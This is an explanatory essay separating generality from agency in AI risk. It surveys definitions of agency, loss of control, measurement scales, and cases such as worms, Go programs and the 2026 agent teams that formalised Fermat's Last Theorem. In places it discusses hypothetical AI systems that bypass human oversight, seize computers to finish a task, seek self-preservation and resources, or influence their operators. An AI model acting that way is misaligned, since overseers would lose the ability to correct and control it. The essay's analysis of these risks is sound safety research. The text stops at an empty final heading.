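# Generality and agency as separate dimensions of AI risk

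## The two dimensions and the four kinds of system they separate

In the study of AI risk, generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system performs well, and agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions itself. A system can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a program may be able to discuss tax law, cooking and organic chemistry but take no action except replying. Another may perform only one task, but repeat it on thousands of computers without its author's involvement. People who write about advanced AI often conflate the two properties because phrases like "more powerful AI" cover both. When someone claims that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, it therefore helps to ask whether the AI would need to be general, agentic or both.

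If a government requires human approval for every action an AI takes, users can still misuse the answers it gives them. Rules that restrict only broadly capable models don't cover specialised programs that run unattended.

"Catastrophe" also covers more than one kind of event. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster gets a model to write a thousand convincing letters. The system may work exactly as its user asked. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market, and classifies loss of control as a malfunction.

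Researchers define loss of control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if the system is just erratic and has no goal. It also uses a distinction from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems bypass or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they face competitive pressure or trust the systems' judgement.

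### Performance, generality and agency

Performance is how well a system does a given task, regardless of how many tasks it can do. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do nothing outside arithmetic, so it has very high performance and almost no generality. A good handyman has broader but more modest abilities. He can hang a door, mend a tap, patch a roof and wire a lamp, all to a decent standard, but he isn't suited to specialist work such as restoring a violin.

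How general a system is depends on what counts as a decent standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes performance as depth and generality as breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold of performance. A higher threshold makes the same system less general. The paper classifies the chat models of 2023 as general by the standard of an unskilled person but narrow by the standard of the median skilled adult, which they met only on a few jobs such as short essays and simple code. A narrow system is therefore one that performs well, by a given standard, in one domain or a few related ones.

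A travel agent has agency that a guidebook lacks, even if both know the same hotels. When a customer asks for a week in Lisbon for under a thousand euros, the travel agent picks the flights, books a room, and finds another room if the hotel turns out to be full. This example shows two components of agency. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without step-by-step human direction, and the travel agent shows it by booking without calling the customer at every step. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring them about, and the travel agent shows it by finding the other room. An alarm clock has a little autonomy but hardly any goal-directedness, since it rings whether or not anyone is in the bed.

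Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "agent" still has no standard definition, and that it may be applied to both a program that merely calls a tool and one that pursues a long objective by itself.

The term "affordances" helps separate agency from its consequences. A system's affordances are the actions open to it, and so the effects it can have on the world. Two travel agents may be equally shrewd and independent, but the one who holds the customer's credit card can do much more good or harm.

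### Five running examples

If one splits each dimension crudely in two, four combinations result.

| | Little or no agency | Some or much agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A model that only proposes drug molecules | A self-spreading computer worm; a Go-playing program |
| **General** | A chat model that only answers questions | A 2026 AI agent that carries out long software projects |

A model that proposes drug molecules takes a specification, such as binding to a particular protein, and returns candidate structures. Chemists decide which to make and test. The model may be better than any chemist at this one job, but it does nothing else and does not act on its suggestions. The best-known similar system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman at that task.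 Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually consider it an agent, since it takes no action beyond making its prediction.

A computer worm is much cruder than AlphaFold but much more active. It probes addresses on a network until it finds a computer with the security flaw it was built to exploit, then sends a copy of itself through the flaw and starts that copy, which does the same. No person directs it after its release. The classic worm contains no machine learning, and it fails against any computer whose owner has repaired the flaw. It belongs in the right-hand column almost wholly because of its autonomy. Its goal-directedness is slight, because its author decided in advance everything it can do, and it can't try another approach when its attack fails. Chai and Railton make a similar point about motion-sensitive light switches, which respond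 to the world in a fixed way and which nobody thinks have much agency.

Unlike the worm, the Go-playing program plans and adapts. On each turn it reads the board, searches many possible continuations, estimates its chance of winning from each, and plays the most promising move. When the opponent does something unexpected, it changes course and still aims to win. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that made this approach famous, learned from professional games and from playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which Morris and colleagues place above every human player, learned from self-play alone. Within the game, such a program has far more agency than the worm, but its affordances are narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game. The program therefore shares a cell with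 the worm, although it has superhuman skills in a closed world while the worm has poor skills in an open one.

The chat model that only answers questions is a question-answering system, which older texts call an oracle. A person types a query, the model returns text, and nothing further happens until the person types again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 as an example. It could handle translation, advice, information retrieval and computer code, but it could act online or in the physical world only through the people who read its replies. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts a user who deploys malicious code that a chatbot wrote with an AI agent that hacks a website itself. Many chat products of 2026 can search the web and run programs, so the example here is a model that only takes in and returns text.

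The last of the five, the 2026 software agent, is a similar language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model observations and carries out the actions it proposes. An engineer sets a goal, such as moving a payments service to a new database without interrupting it. The scaffold shows the model the project's files, runs each command the model proposes, and returns the output, including any error messages. This loop continues, for hours if necessary, until the model reports that it has finished the job or cannot finish it.

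METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how far this can go by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a time horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was loose, with a margin of about five to 66 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

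Long projects of this kind are evidence of agency. The same model can also draft a contract or explain a blood test, which is evidence of generality, though its abilities are uneven. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

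### Degrees, and who sets them

Many systems fall between the four kinds. A driverless taxi plans routes, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic law without a human driver, which makes it more general than a Go program but far less general than a chat model. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room, periodically checks for dust and starts itself when there is enough. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, provided we remember how limited an agent it is. They place each agent in a space of many dimensions rather than on a single scale. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) likewise describes all four of its characteristics of agency as matters of degree, including the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between.

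A system's place on the agency dimension depends partly on what its developers built and partly on how they chose to set it up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and environment stay the same while its designers vary only the user's role, which yields five levels of autonomy. Morris and colleagues allow for the same choice with very general systems. A company could build one and decide not to let it run autonomously, or let it do so only for some purposes.

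Although the two dimensions are conceptually separate, some changes move a system along both. A scaffold that lets a model run code, for example, gives it a new way to act and also lets it solve problems it used to get wrong. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. It accepts the awkward result that a model then scores as more intelligent when it has better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator.

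### Why people think of the two together

The obvious reason is that humans have both generality and agency. People who can solve many kinds of problem also have plans and purposes. Chai and Railton argue that flexible intelligence evolved along with the agency that sustained it. On their account, the earliest living agents had to find food and reproduce. Even a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system, swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a spot on the reef to settle. Animals also learned by acting, when an action turned out differently from what they expected. Over time, the animals that acted in more ways learned to solve more kinds of problem, and this in turn supported more elaborate action.

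Researchers then modeled machine intelligence on this kind of creature. From the 1950s on, as Chai and Railton recount, a common informal picture of machine intelligence was a system with human problem-solving abilities, and humans solve many of their problems by acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recall that the first edition of the field's leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover. Theorists of general intelligence also took the agent as their model. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of fully general intelligence that no real computer could run, is an agent that chooses actions well in every computable environment. In a theory of this sort, the most general possible system is an agent by definition, so nobody has to argue that generality and agency are connected. Current vocabulary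 still links the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves list generality as one of the four dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, goal complexity and the power to affect an environment.

Language models gained their breadth differently, by training on an enormous range of human writing to predict text. Developers added most of the machinery for acting afterwards, in the scaffolds. Chai and Railton still expect agency to become more central as AI research continues. They argue, as they do for animals, that a system that acts can learn from the difference between what it predicted and what happened. They cite AlphaZero, which played better Go without training on human games.

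## What makes a system an agent

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This covers even a thermostat, which reads a room's temperature and switches on the boiler when it falls below a set level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list this definition alongside six later ones, most of which require more. For instance, Franklin and Graesser (1997) require a system to pursue its own agenda, and Shavit and colleagues (2023) require it to work towards goals over an extended period in ways that nobody specified in advance.

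The thermostat clearly fails the 2023 test, but it is harder to say whether it fails the 1997 one. It does seem to be trying to keep the room at 19 degrees, but that may be only the agenda of whoever set the dial.

### Reading goals from behaviour

Decision theory, the study of choice, avoids this problem by looking only at what a system does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the classical version, in which a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and always took the action that served them best. The beliefs are probabilities. The preferences are utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is from the agent's point of view. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how likely the action makes each of them:

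EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Suppose a motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, while a back road always takes 45. A driver who wants to spend as little time as possible in the car should take the motorway, which averages 42 minutes. A driver whose train leaves in an hour cares only about catching it, so she gives a utility of 1 to any trip under 60 minutes and 0 to the rest. For her the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road has an expected utility of 1. An observer who knows the odds can therefore infer something about what a driver wants from the road she takes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules (a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa may not prefer cocoa to tea), those choices maximise the expected value of some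 utility function.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, objects that the formalism of utility maximisation fits almost anything. Any system, even a stone rolling down a hill, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact history and 0 to every other. Economists can still make predictions with the theory because they assume beforehand that people value things like money and leisure. That assumption is reasonable for shoppers, but nobody has an equivalent one for a powerful future AI, and without one the theory rules out no behaviour.

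The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also works from the outside. An observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. For example, someone playing against a chess program easily predicts that it will take an undefended queen because it is trying to win, even though she has no idea what its code looks like. Ngo agrees that such predictions can be useful, and he keeps Dennett's point that calling something an agent is a choice of model, which suits some levels of description and not others. Nobody would ascribe desires to a single line of the chess program. But the method requires a good guess at the system's goals. Everyone knows what a chess program is for, whereas an observer has much less evidence about the goals of a neural network with a trillion parameters. Our sense of how goals turn into actions also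 comes mostly from knowing other people.

A reader commented under the essay that this overstates the problem, because goals have a fairly simple structure and so there aren't many candidates to consider. The reader also objected that the stance offers no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is.

Both approaches also handle failed attempts poorly. If a beginner at chess leaves her queen open to capture by mistake, an observer who inferred her goals only from her moves would have to conclude that she wanted to lose it. To make sense of the mistake, the observer has to know something about how she was thinking, for example that she was watching the other side of the board. Ngo therefore argues that a definition of agency has to describe a system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour.

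### What a system is for and what it wants

Ngo separates a system's design objectives, meaning whatever designers or evolution selected it to do well at, from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. For example, evolution gave insects the instincts that sustain complex societies, but no insect needs to understand the society it belongs to. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks it describes image classifiers, and probably AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a very high level. A program that plays the stock market brilliantly might even gain a great deal of influence without having any goal that concerns influence.

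The rewards a system received in training don't establish its goals either. In a comment under his essay, Ngo imagines developers who reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem. During training the AI can only think about the problems and has no opportunity to seize more computers. It may have learned to get problems solved by whatever method works, including seizing computers, or only to think them through, and its training record is consistent with both.

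One way to tell whether a system has its own goals is to check whether it performs a search. A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo thinks this is a promising start but sees two problems. First, it is unclear what "explicitly represents" means, since it's hard to point to anything that a human brain represents explicitly. Second, the definition covers both human planners and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters in whichever direction reduces error, without planning beyond the next adjustment.

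Ngo's own proposal is a list of six abilities that a goal-directed system applies when it decides what to do.

Self-awareness, in his sense, means that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It has nothing to do with consciousness. A physics model trained on impersonal data might represent the world in great detail without representing itself. Planning means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. Developers could restrict it, for example by training a system to consider only the order in which to tackle the parts of a question. Consequentialism here means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since many won't lie even when they can see that it would help.

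Scale means that distant or long-delayed effects can change what the system chooses now. Ngo gives an example of its absence. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does, even with money to spare, because they think of the goal as "get a coffee" and not as "maximise the probability that I have coffee". An AI might treat all its goals in the first way. One reader argued that a system that takes over the world to solve a maths problem and a system that just thinks about the problem have the same goal but differ in their degree of agency. Ngo's inclusion of scale among the six traits supports this view, although in his reply about coffee he also describes the goal itself as defined only for an ordinary setting.

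Coherence means that the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. A person who sets an alarm for a morning run and then switches it off lacks some coherence. The goal can change over time, but Ngo requires it to last more than a few minutes. Flexibility means adapting the plan when circumstances change. Ngo calls inflexible behaviour sphexish, after a digger wasp. In a story philosophers often tell, the wasp goes back to inspect its burrow every time someone moves its prey a few centimetres.

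Each trait is a spectrum, and a system counts as goal-directed if it scores high on most of them. This lets Ngo describe many ways of being partly an agent, which expected utility theory cannot do. He says the list is only a starting point. None of the six traits comes with a way to measure it. A commenter also pointed out that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together closely resemble Hubinger's optimiser, with the awkward phrase about explicit representation hidden. Ngo replied that his version requires a system to represent the value of its choices rather than an objective function, but he wasn't sure how much of an improvement this was.

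### Three pillars and the place of intelligence

Bengio and colleagues have the more practical aim of working out what developers would have to remove from an AI to make it safe. They build on frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark and name three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Their example of an agent without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed. They argue that such a person, however intelligent, cannot act on the world. This is slightly too strong, since the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the condition, dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. An intelligent agent can have some effect through a very limited channel, provided that somebody at the other end is paying attention.

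Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that only learns to report accurate probabilities is not, but it becomes goal-directed if its developers make it give one category twice the weight of another. This is a much lower bar than Ngo's. The classifier with unequal weights would score close to zero on his six traits because it doesn't plan, doesn't know that it exists and cannot adapt. Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning, which let an agent aim its actions more precisely.

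Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore remove most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They add that developers can restrict an AI's agency by restricting its intelligence to a narrow range, for instance by training it on limited data for a single task such as driving.

The three-pillar account makes it hard to treat generality and agency as separate. Two copies of a travel-booking assistant could have the same goals, the same credit card and the same freedom to act without asking, while one also knows about train strikes, contract law and wine. On the three-pillar account, that one is more of an agent, even though it differs only in breadth. If knowing more makes a system more agentic by definition, then the definition partly settles whether general systems tend to become agents, before anyone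 looks at a real one. The claim that danger requires agency also becomes, in part, a claim that danger requires generality.

Other accounts have the same overlap. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, choosing between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less independently. Most people would count representation, planning and learning as intelligence, along with the planning and flexibility in Ngo's account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality itself as a dimension of agency.

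There is a decent argument for counting knowledge as part of agency. Agency matters because agents get things done, and an agent that knows nothing gets very little done. A foolish person with a firm goal and plenty of money will probably waste the money. Combining everything that contributes into one measure makes sense for estimating how much damage or good an AI could do in total. But anyone who wants to know which factors a particular catastrophe requires has to be able to vary them one at a time.

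For that purpose, it is better to group goal-directedness, autonomy and affordances together and treat breadth of competence separately. Goal-directedness and autonomy are the two components of agency itself. Affordances belong with them because they determine how far a system's agency reaches, but they should be listed separately because an operator can change them without changing the system. Autonomy is not among Ngo's traits or the three pillars, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find it in some form in all seven definitions they compare. It belongs on the list because a system can have clear goals and good plans and still wait for a person to approve every step.

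Planning involves both goals and knowledge, so it needs its own rule. Whether a system plans at all is part of its goal-directedness, and how well it plans is part of its performance. A chess grandmaster and a beginner both look ahead, and it would be odd to say the grandmaster has more agency because they see further.

This division ignores scale, coherence and self-awareness, so an AI that wants to finish today's invoices and an AI that wants to run the company for the next thirty years count as equally goal-directed. The difference matters a great deal for instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, because a system whose goals extend only to this afternoon has little use for either. The division also ignores where a preference came from, so it does not capture Ngo's distinction between design objectives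 and a system's own goals.

Affordances also depend partly on breadth. An internet connection that an ordinary user would use for shopping and email can give a skilled hacker access to many other people's computers. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that skills such as persuasion and hacking make a wider range of real-world actions possible. The same connection therefore gives a broadly capable model more affordances than a limited one.

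### Six hard cases

The table rates six systems on Ngo's traits, followed by autonomy, affordances and breadth. Ngo himself rated the route planner. The other entries are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

| | Thermostat | Route planner | Computer worm | Go program | Untuned language model | AI proof team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
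| Self-awareness | None | Slight at most | None | None | Little | Some |
| Planning | None | Slight | None | Much, in the game | Little | Much |
| Consequentialism | None | Some | None | Much, in the game | Little | Much |
| Scale | None | One journey | None | One game | None | Days, within one project |
| Coherence | None | Slight | Little | Much | Little | Some |
| Flexibility | None | Some | None | Much, in the game | Little | Much |
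| Autonomy | Much | Little | Much | Much, in the game | None | Much |
| Affordances | One switch | Advice on a screen | Copying itself | Legal moves | Text | Proofs, posts, messages to staff |
| Breadth | One task | One task | One task | One or a few games | Wide | Wide model, one task |

A thermostat fits behavioural accounts of agency well. If we assign it a utility that peaks at 19 degrees, the theory predicts its behaviour perfectly on an ordinary day. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off while the room freezes, because the thermostat has only a fixed response to a reading and no representation of the room itself. It is also more autonomous than most AI products, since it runs all winter without anyone attending to it, but autonomy is easy to achieve in a system that has only one thing to do.

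A **route planner** is almost the reverse. Ngo considers it consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers a different way when traffic is bad. It compares many routes and recalculates after a missed turning, but the driver steers. If the same software runs in a driverless taxi, it gains autonomy and affordances but chooses routes in the same way. If it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street without predicting the jam they will cause, it fails to account for its own influence and so lacks self-awareness in Ngo's sense.

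A **worm** can have enormous effects without having the trait of scale, which concerns whether distant effects influence a system's choices. A worm that has reached a million computers does exactly the same thing on the last as on the first. Its copies run the same program but don't coordinate, so one copy may spend time uselessly attacking a computer that another already controls.

Theorists disagree about whether programs that play games such as Go are goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues call a chess program goal-directed, and the same reasoning applies to Go. They also count implicit planning, as when a network proposes a good move without any visible search. Ngo suspects that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five don't understand what their objectives are or how their actions serve them. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of examples, because AlphaGo looks ahead during play and those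 two systems did not. A program that looks ahead in this way seems goal-directed by any useful standard, though its goal is limited to the game and its plans would never include distracting its opponent.

An **untuned language model** has learned only to predict how human text continues. Bengio and colleagues hold that it isn't goal-directed, because it has no preference about which continuation comes true. Developers usually add goals afterwards, when they train the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. But a scaffold can produce goal-directed behaviour even with an untuned model. At each turn, the scaffold writes a goal into the text and carries out the model's continuation, which is roughly what a person with that goal would have written. In terms of Dennett's levels of description, the model and scaffold together behave like an agent, though the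 model alone only predicts text and would do the same if the text contained the opposite goal.

The **AI proof teams** of 2026 are the hardest of the six. In August a team of dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic, which ran the project with its Claude models, reports that the agents worked for 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

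The agents kept a shared plan with time estimates and revised it, although the estimates were poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving Mazur's theorem, a major component, and the agents finished it that evening. They were also flexible. On the third day, an agent dropped its intended route when another agent pointed out an error in its reasoning. On the ninth, the team found that a statement was false as written, corrected it and completed that whole branch of the proof in under three hours. There are signs of self-awareness too. When a staff member asked in the team chat whether the theorem was now done, one agent worked out what its reply had to include so that colleagues wouldn't overestimate how much had been checked. These excerpts are good evidence that the agents could do such things, but weaker evidence of how often they did, because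 Claude chose most of the excerpts and picked notable moments.

Their coherence depended heavily on software. In earlier attempts, Anthropic reports, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could check the tree to see what remained to prove. Ngo had allowed for something like this, arguing that a group can have the traits of agency even if its members don't have them to the same degree. The agents were still only partly unified. They proved each piece in isolation, so roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

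A second project, by the company Axiom Math, shows that a longer run need not involve more autonomy. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formalization took 24 days, more than twice as long as the Fermat project, but the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. They also supplied part of the plan, in an initial blueprint published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. Anthropic's agents also had a published human proof to follow, but during the run they received only occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

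Both teams had very limited affordances. The Fermat team's agents could do little outside a proof checker, but they also posted to a shared platform, queried it for results and exchanged messages with staff. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI limited to a sealed computer environment still has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it. The messages to staff gave the agents a way to do this, although nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they used them for anything except reporting on their work.

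The Fermat agents were also less narrow than a Go program. Anthropic used a general-purpose model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, in a scaffold built on Claude Code, its ordinary programming tool. A Go program can only play Go, whereas the limits on the Fermat agents came from the job and tools their operators chose, and an operator could change both without retraining the model.

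## How generality is measured, and how real systems score on both dimensions

The model behind the Fermat team is obviously broader than a Go program, but it is hard to measure by how much. A researcher could count the tasks each system does well, test both on tasks that are new to them, or average their success over every possible task. These methods can rank the same two systems differently, and some of them measure agency along with breadth.

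### Levels of performance, with autonomy on its own scale

Morris and colleagues treat performance as depth and generality as breadth, and they sort performance into six levels. Level 0 is software with no AI in it, such as a calculator. An Emerging system, at level 1, equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. From level 2 up, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. A Competent system does at least as well as the median member of that group, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one beats everyone.

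Each level has a narrow column and a general column. Among narrow systems, the grammar checker Grammarly is rated Expert, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is rated Exceptional. The chat models of 2023 are general systems rated Emerging, and no general system is listed at a higher level.

To earn a general rating, a system has to reach a given performance level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't say how many tasks "most" means, but they expect the share to be very high and below 100%, since people also fail at many tasks. They don't offer a test, but they want a benchmark that testers keep adding to, because no list could cover everything an intelligent system might do. This makes a claim of generality much easier to refute than to establish, because a sceptic only has to find tasks that people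 typically manage and the system doesn't. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues still complained that work on general AI lacked empirical grounding, and proposed starting from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

The ratings describe what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it. A product may perform worse in ordinary use. For example, Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but add that it may only be Competent in practice, because most people struggle to write prompts that produce its best images.

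Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how a person and a system divide a task. At level 0 the person does everything. At level 1 the system is a Tool, like a search engine, and at level 2 it is a Consultant, which makes a substantial contribution but only when asked. It becomes a Collaborator at level 3, an Expert that leads the work under human guidance at level 4, and a fully autonomous Agent at level 5. Greater ability makes the higher levels feasible, but a capable system can still be used at a lower one.

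Morris and colleagues expect a narrow system to need more skill than a general one for the same role. A narrow system is likely to succeed as a Consultant if it is Expert, but a general system is likely to succeed even if it is only Emerging, because it may be quite good at its user's particular task despite being mediocre overall.

This scale does not quite measure agency. One of its examples at level 4, one step below full autonomy, is an AI system that advances science by predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold is hardly an agent, but it ranks high on this scale because it does the central intellectual work.

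In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed level 5, full autonomy, as out of reach, and thought it would likely require a general system rated Exceptional or Superhuman. Developers have since given agents substantial autonomy without such a system. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days with occasional instructions, though their model was far below the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues could fairly reply that level 5 assumes a system that behaves as people want without continuous supervision and consults them when it should. On that reading, the scale is partly advice about when full autonomy would be sensible, which companies can ignore.

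### Familiar tasks and new ones

Counting the tasks a system can do leaves out how it learned to do them. Two programs might each play fifty board games well, one because its developers trained it on all fifty and the other because it can read a rulebook. Ngo calls the first method the task-based approach to AI and compares it to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. The second kind of system takes on new tasks with little or no specific training by generalising from earlier experience.

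His example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. Without further training, it achieved the best results of its time on several other language tasks. Humans also generalise. Evolution and childhood gave people skills such as abstraction, language and guessing what others think, and adults use them in jobs that their ancestors never did.

Ngo regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, since the boundary between one task and another is rather arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played against people, who have different styles, which could count as one task or two.

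He expected task-based training to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman driverless cars well before the other approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought running a company was different, because a chief executive has to weigh competitors, governments, the firm's culture and the next few decades, and there are far too few chief executives for a system to learn the job by imitation. An AI would, in his view, have to learn general skills elsewhere and apply them to the job. In mathematics, at least, general-purpose models have since done very well, but developers also train them hard on mathematical problems, so their success is not clear evidence for generalisation.

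In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described three ways to think about generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thinks they belong together because a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but has to make better use of limited information when data are scarce or the task is long.

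Acting coherently for months sounds more like agency than generality, and coherence is one of Ngo's own six traits of a goal-directed system. But his view has some merit, because a long project usually involves different kinds of tasks. Someone renovating a kitchen has to measure, budget, negotiate with suppliers and check the plumber's work. A system that can finish long projects is therefore probably fairly broad, and tests of long tasks, such as METR's time horizon, measure some breadth along with agency.

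### Uneven ability and borrowed breadth

Current models are hard to give a single rating for breadth because their abilities are uneven. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call them superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, which they define as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. AI systems have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have also rewritten Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. If a system's weakest skills decide its overall level, it can have extraordinary strengths long before it qualifies as AGI, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things.

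For safety, the order in which a system acquires skills may matter more than its overall level. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. They want developers to list a model's level for each skill in its documentation.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) also argue, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, that the choice of which tasks to measure always reflects what the chooser values. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Those models were bad at arithmetic and often wrong about facts, so the claim implies that these abilities are less important, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two researchers never explain why. They also object that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explanation.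 Under the definition Morris and colleagues use, a system could count as fully general without being able to cook. The objection is a little harsh, since Morris and colleagues do mention that robots lag behind other AI, but that lag explains why the omission is convenient more than why it is right.

For assessing the risk of a particular catastrophe, a more practical way to choose is to list the skills it would require. An AI may have all of them even if it can't do unrelated tasks such as cooking.

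A harder problem is whether a collection of narrow systems counts as general. A smartphone with two hundred apps can translate a menu, plan a route, identify a bird and play chess, so it is quite general if we count tasks. Most people would still call it a collection of narrow programs, because an ordinary app can't learn a new skill and the owner has to carry information between apps herself. If she gets an eviction notice and no app covers it, her ordinary apps can't learn to help with it.

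Morris and colleagues do place one collection in their general column: Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. It appears at level 0 because people do the work. It can handle almost any new task because its workers can learn the task. A collection of AI programs could be general in the same way if some of them could make new programs on demand. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report that the engineer Eric Drexler imagines something like this, with specialised AI tools doing more and more of the work of AI development. They add that a system of such tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every part is specialised.

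Genewein and colleagues avoid the question of where one system ends and another begins by allowing a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They compare it with large, well-coordinated groups of experts instead of with one person. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that most benchmarks still test one model at a time. A tester who does this could rate every member of a capable team as narrow and miss what the team can do.

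### One score over all environments

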